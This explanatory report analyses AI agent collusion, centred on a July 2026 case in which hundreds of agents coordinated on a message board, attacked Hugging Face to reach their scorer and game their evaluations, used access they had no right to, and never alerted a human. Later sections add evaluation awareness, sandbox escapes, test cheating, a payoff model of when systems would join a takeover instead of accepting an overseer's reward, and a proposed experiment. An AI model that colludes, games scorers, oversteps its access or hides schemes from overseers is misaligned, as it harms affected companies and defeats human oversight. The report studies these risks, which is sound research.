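Agent 53927, an early volunteer, agreed to a test that could cause an irrecoverable crash. It promised to report the result but never did, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned against repeating the test.

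Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run a test that would probably make it lose its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was already poisoned, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently decided to go ahead, though the investigators did not confirm that it did.

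Other agents urged one called EARLY[big] to end its run for an experiment while it still had a very large budget. It was poisoned too, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators could not determine what happened next.

Agent 49903 had invented one of these kinds of experiment, and several others had tried it, but 49903 cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its work. It thought it already had an answer that would probably pass. It estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance, and perhaps more than a 20% chance, of ruining its run, and could help in fewer than 5% of cases.

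### Holds, vetoes and owners

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and connections, so one agent could easily destroy another's work. To prevent this, the agents adopted some rules. An agent could announce a hold, which asked the others to leave something alone. It could own a file, which meant only that agent should change it. An agent planning something risky could announce the plan and give the others time to veto it. Programmers use similar rules for shared code, so the agents probably drew on their training data.

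The rules worked well once, when a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate, which the investigators call D, had a copy, but restoring it would break the rule that only the owner could write the file. D looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. None came, so D restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked D.

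A veto could also make an agent drop a plan entirely. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private data set, and asked the others for their consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security. The objection was narrow, since the agents were already using systems they had no right to use, but the first agent obeyed the veto even though nobody could have forced it to.

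In other cases the rules failed. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to respond, and went ahead. Another found that its work had changed even though it had declared a hold, and suspected someone "reckless or malign". A third continued to respect a hold although it noted that many agents were violating it. Still, Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that her overall impression is that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes.

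The agents also had to learn whom to believe, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These signatures show that the same agent wrote two messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had set up signatures and together sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

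A signature makes impersonation harder, but it does not make a promise enforceable. The agents had nothing like the automatic contracts that helped the players in CoopEval, yet they kept to many of their rules. This is less surprising than it would be in the prisoner's dilemma, because two agents that both need a file to stay intact lose little by respecting each other's holds. Most of the trouble on the board looks like what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, a failure among agents with the same goal.

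### Why agents joined the attack

To find out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the hour with the most new arrivals. Each of the 100 could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
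| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the software in its task restored or replaced | 25 |
| Helping or strengthening the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to learn something that would help them pass, and only about a fifth gave helping others as a reason. Three-quarters did not mention an assignment or a division of labour, which is further evidence against a strict hierarchy. The motives overlap, though, because an agent that planned to post what it learned about the scorer would also have been helping its peers, even if it didn't write that down.

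More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly. This share may not hold for OpenAI's agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands never found the board, and those that did were usually looking for a way to cheat.

Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using access it should not have had. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and then justified continuing. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

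### Why nobody told a person

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no user to tell, though by then the group had internet access and, as Cotra points out, could have sent an email. One agent saw a private key exposed in some records and called for urgent containment, but it raised this with the other agents on the board rather than with a person.

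Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, had expected a single informer to bring down any conspiracy of this kind. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting, there would be about a 5% chance (0.9975^1200) that none did. So either each agent was even less likely to report, or their decisions were not independent. Patel suggests that copies of one model with similar prompts are "like one guy, really". If so, adding more agents would have made a report only slightly more likely.

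The agents' silence is also poor evidence of loyalty. Most of the July agents never seem to have considered choosing a side, which the models in the peer-preservation tests had to do. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, because nearly everything they tried to conceal was meant to get past automated checks. Nobody offered them anything for reporting, so the case does not show whether a reward would have led some of them to report the group.

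### One model, with practice in collaborating

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the case a major warning shot. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems" that includes "enlightened self-sacrifice" in *Import AI 471* (2026), and argues that people are much worse at coordinating. The investigators did not compare the agents with a group of people, and the 40-second veto and the days of needless work suggest that a competent human team could have done better in some respects.

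"AI systems" is also a broad term for this group, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one experimental OpenAI model and nearly all the rest ran on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had the same kind of task and usually the same difficulty with it. The case therefore fits the collusion reading's claim about copies, but it cannot test Drexler's argument that agents with different origins and goals would find it harder to collude.

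The agents had some earlier experience of cooperating. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Cotra writes that, according to OpenAI's report, this training used an approved collaboration tool, and some agents in training also used unapproved message boards, which may have earned them rewards. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that in May, an agent that lacked a file for its task considered leaving a note to ask whether another agent had it. Cotra adds that training cannot have rewarded the whole July plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. They seem to have combined a habit of working together with a general ability to plan.

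Patel suggests that such a habit could form if a developer gives a group of agents one shared reward, because an agent that helps a teammate also raises its own reward. Training would favour helpful agents even if they cared only about their own results, and the habit could persist in a test where each agent has its own score. The agents may also have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. Before it hesitated, KAM1196A wrote, "We should obey collective." That is closer to obedience than to concern for others, and a developer might correct it by teaching agents whose instructions to follow.

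### What the investigators could check

The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and do most of the analysis. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages. It made errors that they noticed only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no sign of this.

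The size of the group and the volume of its messages are well supported, because the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. The tracing also let them follow projects from one agent to the next. Before the tracing, Cotra says, they did not know whether the holds and vetoes had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. The claims about motives are much less secure, because they depend on an AI model's labels for reasoning that is often hard to interpret.

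OpenAI chose the dates that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covered, allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One reader commenting on the report on the forum LessWrong still objected that OpenAI should not take credit for an independent investigation with such restrictive terms.

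### A prize that nobody had to divide

Even if every detail in the report is right, the case is weak evidence about whether colluding agents would quarrel over what they gained. Each agent had its own task and score, so one agent's success took nothing away from another, and a method that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them at once. The agents were therefore not competing for a limited prize, as they would be with the 100 points or the 100 hours of machine time.

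This changes the theory as well. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of passing when it works alone, 20% when two agents share what they learn, and 30% when three do. If two of them cut out the third, their own chances fall from 30% to 20%. More generally, let f(n) be each member's chance in a group of n agents, and suppose that extra members never lower it. A subgroup of k agents that left would have a chance of f(k) each, and

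f(k) ≤ f(n) whenever k ≤ n.

No subgroup can gain by leaving, so full sharing is in the core. Unlike in the majority game with 100 points, the agents on the board would have gained nothing by excluding another agent, and they would have lost its help.

Extra members sometimes got in the way, since too many agents using one connection could interfere with each other. The agents quarrelled or complained about this kind of interference, over a file that someone had overwritten or a queue that was too full. This slightly supports the conflict reading, but the disputes were about tools rather than the prize.

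Although all the agents could share the prize, an agent could still have read what the others posted, contributed nothing and spent its whole budget on its own task. Wijk and colleagues did not notice this kind of free-riding, although agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks. They found only a few explicit trades, such as two agents agreeing to watch each other's files in case one stopped running. The July agents shared freely without being told to cooperate, whereas o3 withheld information in the experiment by Yadav, Black and Sourbut even though it had been told to cooperate.

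To test how agents behave when they compete for a limited prize, a researcher could tell one group that any number can pass and another that only the ten best will. In the second group, an agent that posts a useful discovery helps its rivals. If that group still shared as much as the first, that would be strong evidence against the conflict reading. Nobody can run this test on the main model from July, because OpenAI has deactivated it, but researchers could use other models.

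### How much the helpers gave up

The sacrifices on the board look like the best evidence that agents would put the group first. How much they prove depends on what each agent thought it was giving up. Suppose that an experiment is certain to ruin an agent's run, but raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, which means three extra passes on average. Let q be the agent's own chance of passing without the experiment, and w the value it puts on another agent's pass, compared with its own. It should volunteer if

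3w > q.

If q is 60%, an agent will volunteer only if it values another agent's pass at more than a fifth of its own. If q is 2%, valuing it at more than 0.7% of its own is enough. An agent that considers itself almost certain to fail will therefore volunteer even if it cares very little about the others. EARLY[big] said its own prospects were near zero, and another agent, which accepted what its recruiter called "permadeath", also believed it was poisoned. Agent 49903, which expected to pass, withdrew.

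Since OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had. Some volunteers may have given up a nearly certain pass. But they did not know they could pass this way, and their motives depend on what they believed.

Many agents helped others to their own detriment, including some that had something to lose. KAM1196A still had budget left and plainly aimed to use it. Agents spent time on other agents' problems even though, by their own account, this did nothing for their own tasks. One agent whose task was possible solved it properly, then used the result to confirm that the shared method worked for everyone else. Tests on the evening of July 9 also seem to have ruined several runs. Seven agents stopped within five minutes, and no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stop. The investigators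 did not confirm the cause.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that the agents were purely selfish, unless they were just obeying requests. Cotra judges that their altruism "was not absolute", because they would accept a loss when the benefit to the others was large and often refused when it was small. An agent that values another's pass at a fifth of its own would behave in much this way. But such an agent would not share machine time equally out of kindness alone, because each hour it gave up would give another agent only one hour. It would have to value the other agent's hour at least as much as its own, and the agents in the July case did not need to care that much to act as they did.

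## How far the results carry to deployed systems

The agents in the July case had no prize to divide, and nobody offered them a reward for reporting the others. The situation that worries people most has five features, and no family of experiments includes all of them:

- The systems have goals of their own, and those goals differ.
- They could gain something large, such as control of a data centre, and a bigger share for one leaves less for the rest.
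- An overseer can reward a system for staying loyal, or stop it.
- The attempt may fail.
- If it succeeds, nobody outside the group can enforce the promises that the systems made to each other.

| Experiments | Different goals of their own | Large rival prize | Overseer who can reward or stop them | Uncertain success | No outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum and dictator games | No | Rival, but only points | No | Only for ultimatum proposers | No, software pays out the shares |
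| Ali's bargaining games | No, set by prompt | Rival, but only points | No | Yes | No, software carries out the plan |
| Diplomacy and the *Survivor* game | No, set by prompt | Rival, but only a win in a game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lakes and energy reserves | No, set by prompt | Partly, since the stock regrows | No | Partly | Yes, except in versions with automatic laws |
| Price setting and auctions | No, set by prompt | Partly, simulated profits | Only in some auctions | Yes | Yes |
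| Peer-preservation tests | Partly, since no prompt asks for protection | No | Yes, with a threat of retraining in one version | Little | Nothing to enforce |
| The July 2026 case | No, the agents had similar tasks | No | Yes, but with no reward for reporting | Yes | Yes |

Most games with a rival prize have no overseer, so an agent that deserts its partners can only join other agents. Agrawal and colleagues' auction comes closest to combining a rival prize with an overseer, because a regulator threatened sellers who were competing for the same buyers. But the regulator offered no reward for reporting a cartel, and the sellers' goal of making a profit came from the prompt.

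### Borrowed goals, copies, small stakes and short games

In Keppo and colleagues' market, one line of the prompt set how far ahead each seller should look when maximising profit. The researchers first checked that the agents followed this instruction. Two sellers instructed to consider only the present charged roughly the competitive price, and in single-period tests the agents came within 5% of the prices that theory predicts. These checks show that the agents could pursue the goals they were given, but not what goals they would pursue without such instructions.

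Deployed agents, like those in the experiments, get most of their goals from prompts, and Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers regardless of what goes on inside the seller. A pricing experiment can therefore be good evidence about deployed pricing agents. It is much weaker evidence about a system that turns against its overseer, since no overseer would knowingly write that goal into the prompt.

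Another problem is that some experiments use the same model for every agent. In Ali's games, every action comes from a separate call to one model, so the three representatives differ only in what they read. Replacing some copies with another company's model may not add much variety, because language models learn from similar text. Keppo and colleagues got a much bigger change by pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, a simple program that learns by trial and reward. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning, compared with 22% for two patient language models. They suggest that the program could not interpret the language model's cooperative pricing. Deployed language models would probably understand each other better than the program did.

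It is also hard to give a model real stakes. Fan and colleagues told responders that the 100 tokens "have real monetary value", but a model has no use for the money. A larger number in the prompt would not help much, because a model could treat a billion tokens the same as 100. Computing budgets are more promising as stakes, since several of the July agents reasoned at length about whether to give theirs up.

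Many games are also too short to show how behaviour changes over time. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, most models initially contributed about as much as people do, so they would have looked human if the game had lasted one round. People usually contribute less in later rounds, but by the end seven of the eleven models were contributing more than at the start, three the same amount and one less.

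Some behaviours can occur only when agents interact over time. *SCARCE* (2026) studies coding agents that compete for slots over long projects. The behaviours it categorises include reopening a settled deal after a surprise and turning down a better option to stay loyal to a coalition. An agent cannot do either in an ultimatum game that ends after one answer.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent that knows it is in an experiment may behave differently from one that believes its work is real. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference "evaluation awareness." In many games an agent hardly needs this ability, because the prompt identifies the situation as an experiment. For example, Fan and colleagues told responders, "You are participating in an economic decision-making experiment called the Ultimatum Game."

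Models can often recognise less obvious tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A measure called AUROC gives the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks the two correctly gets 1.

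The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored its predecessors. The test records were mostly short questions, so the figures may not hold for games. The figures also depend on which model produced the real conversations, because every model in a side experiment rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most realistic. The most important limit is that Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working.

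Newer evidence suggests that models consider whether they are being tested, and that this can make them behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

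The models' beliefs about what the test was for seem to explain this result. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, but the same thing could easily happen in an experiment on collusion. An agent offered 25 points to report its partner might think this tests honesty and report, or think it tests whether it accepts bribes and refuse.

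Anthropic's latest models show a similar problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. When Anthropic inspected the models' internal activity during safety audits, it found signs that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 36% of Opus 5.5's, 35% of Mythos 5.1's and 32% of Opus 5's, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

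These percentages don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, which is cheema's main complaint. In another Anthropic test, with more than 1,800 scenarios and a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off environment for running an AI system), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If recognising tests were the main reason for the improvement, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 should have had similar rates, since their awareness scores are almost the same. Better training probably explains much of the difference, although the awareness scores and these rates come from different tests.

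A direct way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also seemed to exploit weak scoring software about as often as Opus 5.5 did, so it may have avoided only the most obvious bait.

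Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such evaluations. No simple correction will work, because this awareness can make behavior better or worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it knew about the test, while OpenAI's models respected fewer warnings. The July agents knew they were in an evaluation and went looking for the scorer, but their attack still reached a real company. A model that mistakes real work for a test, as some of OpenAI's apparently did, could do harm that it believes is imaginary.

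### When joining is worth more than the overseer's offer

A simple model can show how an overseer's strength and the systems' distrust of each other work together. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose a system can help to seize a prize worth 100 or accept an offer from the overseer worth R. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, s the share the system expects, and d the fraction of the prize that it expects disputes to destroy. Failure pays nothing. The system joins if

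p × s × (1 − d) × 100 > R.

If two systems expect to share the prize equally and to lose a fifth of it to disputes, then s is 0.5 and d is 0.2. Joining is worth 20 when the chance of success is 50%, and 32 when it is 80%, so an offer of 25 is enough at 50% but too low at 80%. The table shows what joining is worth for other values, and so how much the overseer has to offer.

| Chance of success | No disputes | 20% lost to disputes | 40% lost | 60% lost |
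|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 38 | 28.5 | 19 |

The overseer benefits when the systems expect disputes with each other. If the systems have an 80% chance of success, an offer of 25 works as long as they expect to lose at least 37.5% of the prize to disputes. With a weaker overseer, they might expect to succeed 95% of the time, and the same offer works only if they expect to lose about 47%. A weaker overseer therefore has to offer more unless the systems expect to lose more to disputes.

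Distrust can also prevent an attempt from starting. At 80% and d = 0.2, if a system thinks there is a 25% chance that its partner will report the plan and ruin it, the chance of success drops to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, and joining is worth only 24. The offer of 25 is now better, partly because each system knows that the other has received it too. Copies that expect to make the same choice would not have this doubt, so joining would still be worth 32 to them.

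Overseers can also penalize failed attempts, but a given penalty deters less as the overseer gets weaker. A penalty of F lowers the expected value of joining by (1 − p) × F. With d at 0.2 and an offer of 25, a penalty of 35 is enough when the chance of success is 80%. At 95% the penalty would have to be 260, because the system would expect to incur it only one time in twenty. Systems may also know their chances better than the overseer does. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari cites a warning in Anthropic's risk report that models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe.

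The overseer's promise also has to be believable. At a 50% chance of success and d = 0.2, joining is worth 20, so an offer of 25 fails if the system thinks it has less than an 80% chance of receiving the reward. An overseer who has broken earlier promises to AI systems would have to offer more.

Disputes can deter systems from joining together only if the systems expect them. Suppose two systems expect to lose 20% of the prize to disputes but actually lose 60%. They join because the attempt seems to be worth 32, then end up with 16, and the overseer has still lost control. Borah's results give reason to worry about this, since most of the kings ruined the pool against their own interest. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that agents might also make their disputes worse by punishing each other. In the public goods game with punishment, contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most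 on punishing, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. The two models that never punished anyone kept their contributions level.

Anything that helps the systems keep their promises has the opposite effect. If software could guarantee equal shares, d would fall to zero and joining would be worth 40 at an 80% chance of success. *Does the grand coalition form?* shows that, in theory, n agents all join one coalition within n − 1 moves if agreements bind, merging benefits the agents in the long run, and members use a far-sighted rule to share the gains. Such a coalition may be efficient for its members but a cartel to everyone else, and the theory does not distinguish between the two. It also assumes that agents make no mistakes and hide nothing, so real coalitions would follow this pattern less closely.

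When the prize doesn't have to be divided, as in July, each system gets all of it. For a prize of 100, joining is then worth an average of 50 at a 50% chance of success and 80 at an 80% chance. An offer that would end a fight over machine time might therefore not stop two systems from switching off a monitor.

The model assumes that a system compares the amounts consistently, but only one of Bin Tareaf's twelve small models clearly did. The assumption is plausible for stronger models, since agent 49903 in the July case estimated the odds in roughly this way before it withdrew from its experiment. The model also assumes that half the prize is worth half as much as the whole. A system that needs 60 hours of machine time to reach its goal would gain nothing from 50 hours, so it would have less reason to join and more reason to fight.

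### An experiment that could separate the readings

A useful experiment would vary the things that the three readings disagree about and leave everything else alone. Suppose two agents do ordinary programming work for a simulated company. By filing false usage figures together, they could free 100 hours of machine time. Either can report the plan through the company's normal channel for a reward in machine time, and the company rewards both if both report. Researchers would vary four things:

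- **Models:** the agents are copies of one model, or run on models from different companies.
- **Prize:** the agents have to divide the 100 hours, or they switch off a limit on usage, which is worth 100 hours to each.
- **Overseer:** audits stop half of such schemes, or only a fifth. The agents can learn this from records of earlier audits.
- **Shares:** software guarantees whatever division the agents agree on, or nothing does.

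Combining these in every way gives 16 conditions. In each, the researchers would raise the reward step by step across separate runs to find the reward at which the agents start to report. The table shows where two selfish agents should switch if each is sure the other will join, they split the hours equally, and they expect to lose 40% of the prize to disputes when nothing guarantees their shares.

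| Prize | Audits stop half of schemes | Audits stop a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to divide, shares not guaranteed | 15 | 24 |
| Hours to divide, shares guaranteed | 25 | 40 |
| Usage limit switched off for both | 50 | 80 |

Switching points close to these would favour the conflict reading, especially if agents with guaranteed shares needed much larger rewards to switch. Agents running on different models should also switch for smaller rewards than copies of the same model, because they have more reason to doubt each other.

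Copies that merely expect to make the same choice should switch when offers are near the values in the table. If agents understood offers far above those values and still refused them, this would look like loyalty and favour the collusion reading, as it would in a peer-preservation test with a growing reward. The case for collusion would be stronger if the agents also needed no guarantee to trust each other.

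If rewording the files had as much effect as changing the payoffs, that would again favour the sceptical reading. The shared prize is a further check. It leaves nothing to divide, so software that guarantees a division should make no difference. If it does make a difference, the agents are reacting to the mention of a guarantee rather than to what it does for them.

The results may well be mixed, with copies of the same model refusing almost any offer to break with each other, while agents from different companies betray each other. That would support the collusion interpretation for companies that run one model everywhere, as well as Drexler's advice to use different models.

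Researchers should set the agents' goals outside the prompt, which they could do by training each model beforehand to favour a particular kind of project. Each agent would then have a use for the hours in every task. People would still have chosen these goals, but the task would contain no instruction to be selfish. *SCARCE*'s categories would help classify the agents' behaviour, since renegotiating a deal after an audit is different from breaking it.

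To deal with evaluation awareness, the researchers could count how often agents mention a test, question them afterwards as Li and colleagues did, and repeat some runs with peralice's added line. If that line changed the switching point, the other results would be doubtful too. They could also follow OpenAI's example and compare the runs with records of real agents that share machines. These records would mostly contain small disputes over queues and files, but nobody should give deployed agents a real chance to take over a company's computers to test whether they would.

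The experiment would need a manageable number of runs: 352 at a single reward level, with 22 in each of the 16 conditions. Each main comparison would then have 176 runs on either side, enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points around a rate of 50% about four times out of five. Testing whether the effect of guaranteed shares is 15 points larger when the prize must be divided would take about four times as many runs. Using several reward levels would multiply both totals.

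### Studies that already cover part of the ground

Keppo and colleagues used a similar design, although their main experiments varied only one thing about the sellers at a time. They also report that GPT-5-mini, which they used as a check, was sensitive to instructions to avoid collusion, whereas forbidding collusion had no such effect in the experiment Lee cites. An overseer's instructions may therefore affect some models and not others. But no seller in these markets could earn anything by reporting its competitor.

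Tewolde and colleagues went further on enforcement in CoopEval, where they tested different pairings of models with and without binding contracts. This covers two of the four factors. However, they ran each combination too few times to show much about whether copies of the same model need contracts less than different models do, and they did not include an overseer.

*Colosseum* (2026) may offer the most suitable setting. It audits agents that are supposed to cooperate and compares how often they collude unprompted across model sizes and environments. In one sample run, agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash propose which of them should triage, review or test a software problem, based on cost and skill. These agents have ordinary work to do, so a researcher could add a prize and an informer's reward without turning the task into a game. A first experiment could have the agents divide hours under four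 conditions, combining a strong or weak overseer with guaranteed or unguaranteed shares. If guaranteeing shares did not raise the reward needed to make agents report, expected disputes over shares were probably not deterring the agents from colluding.
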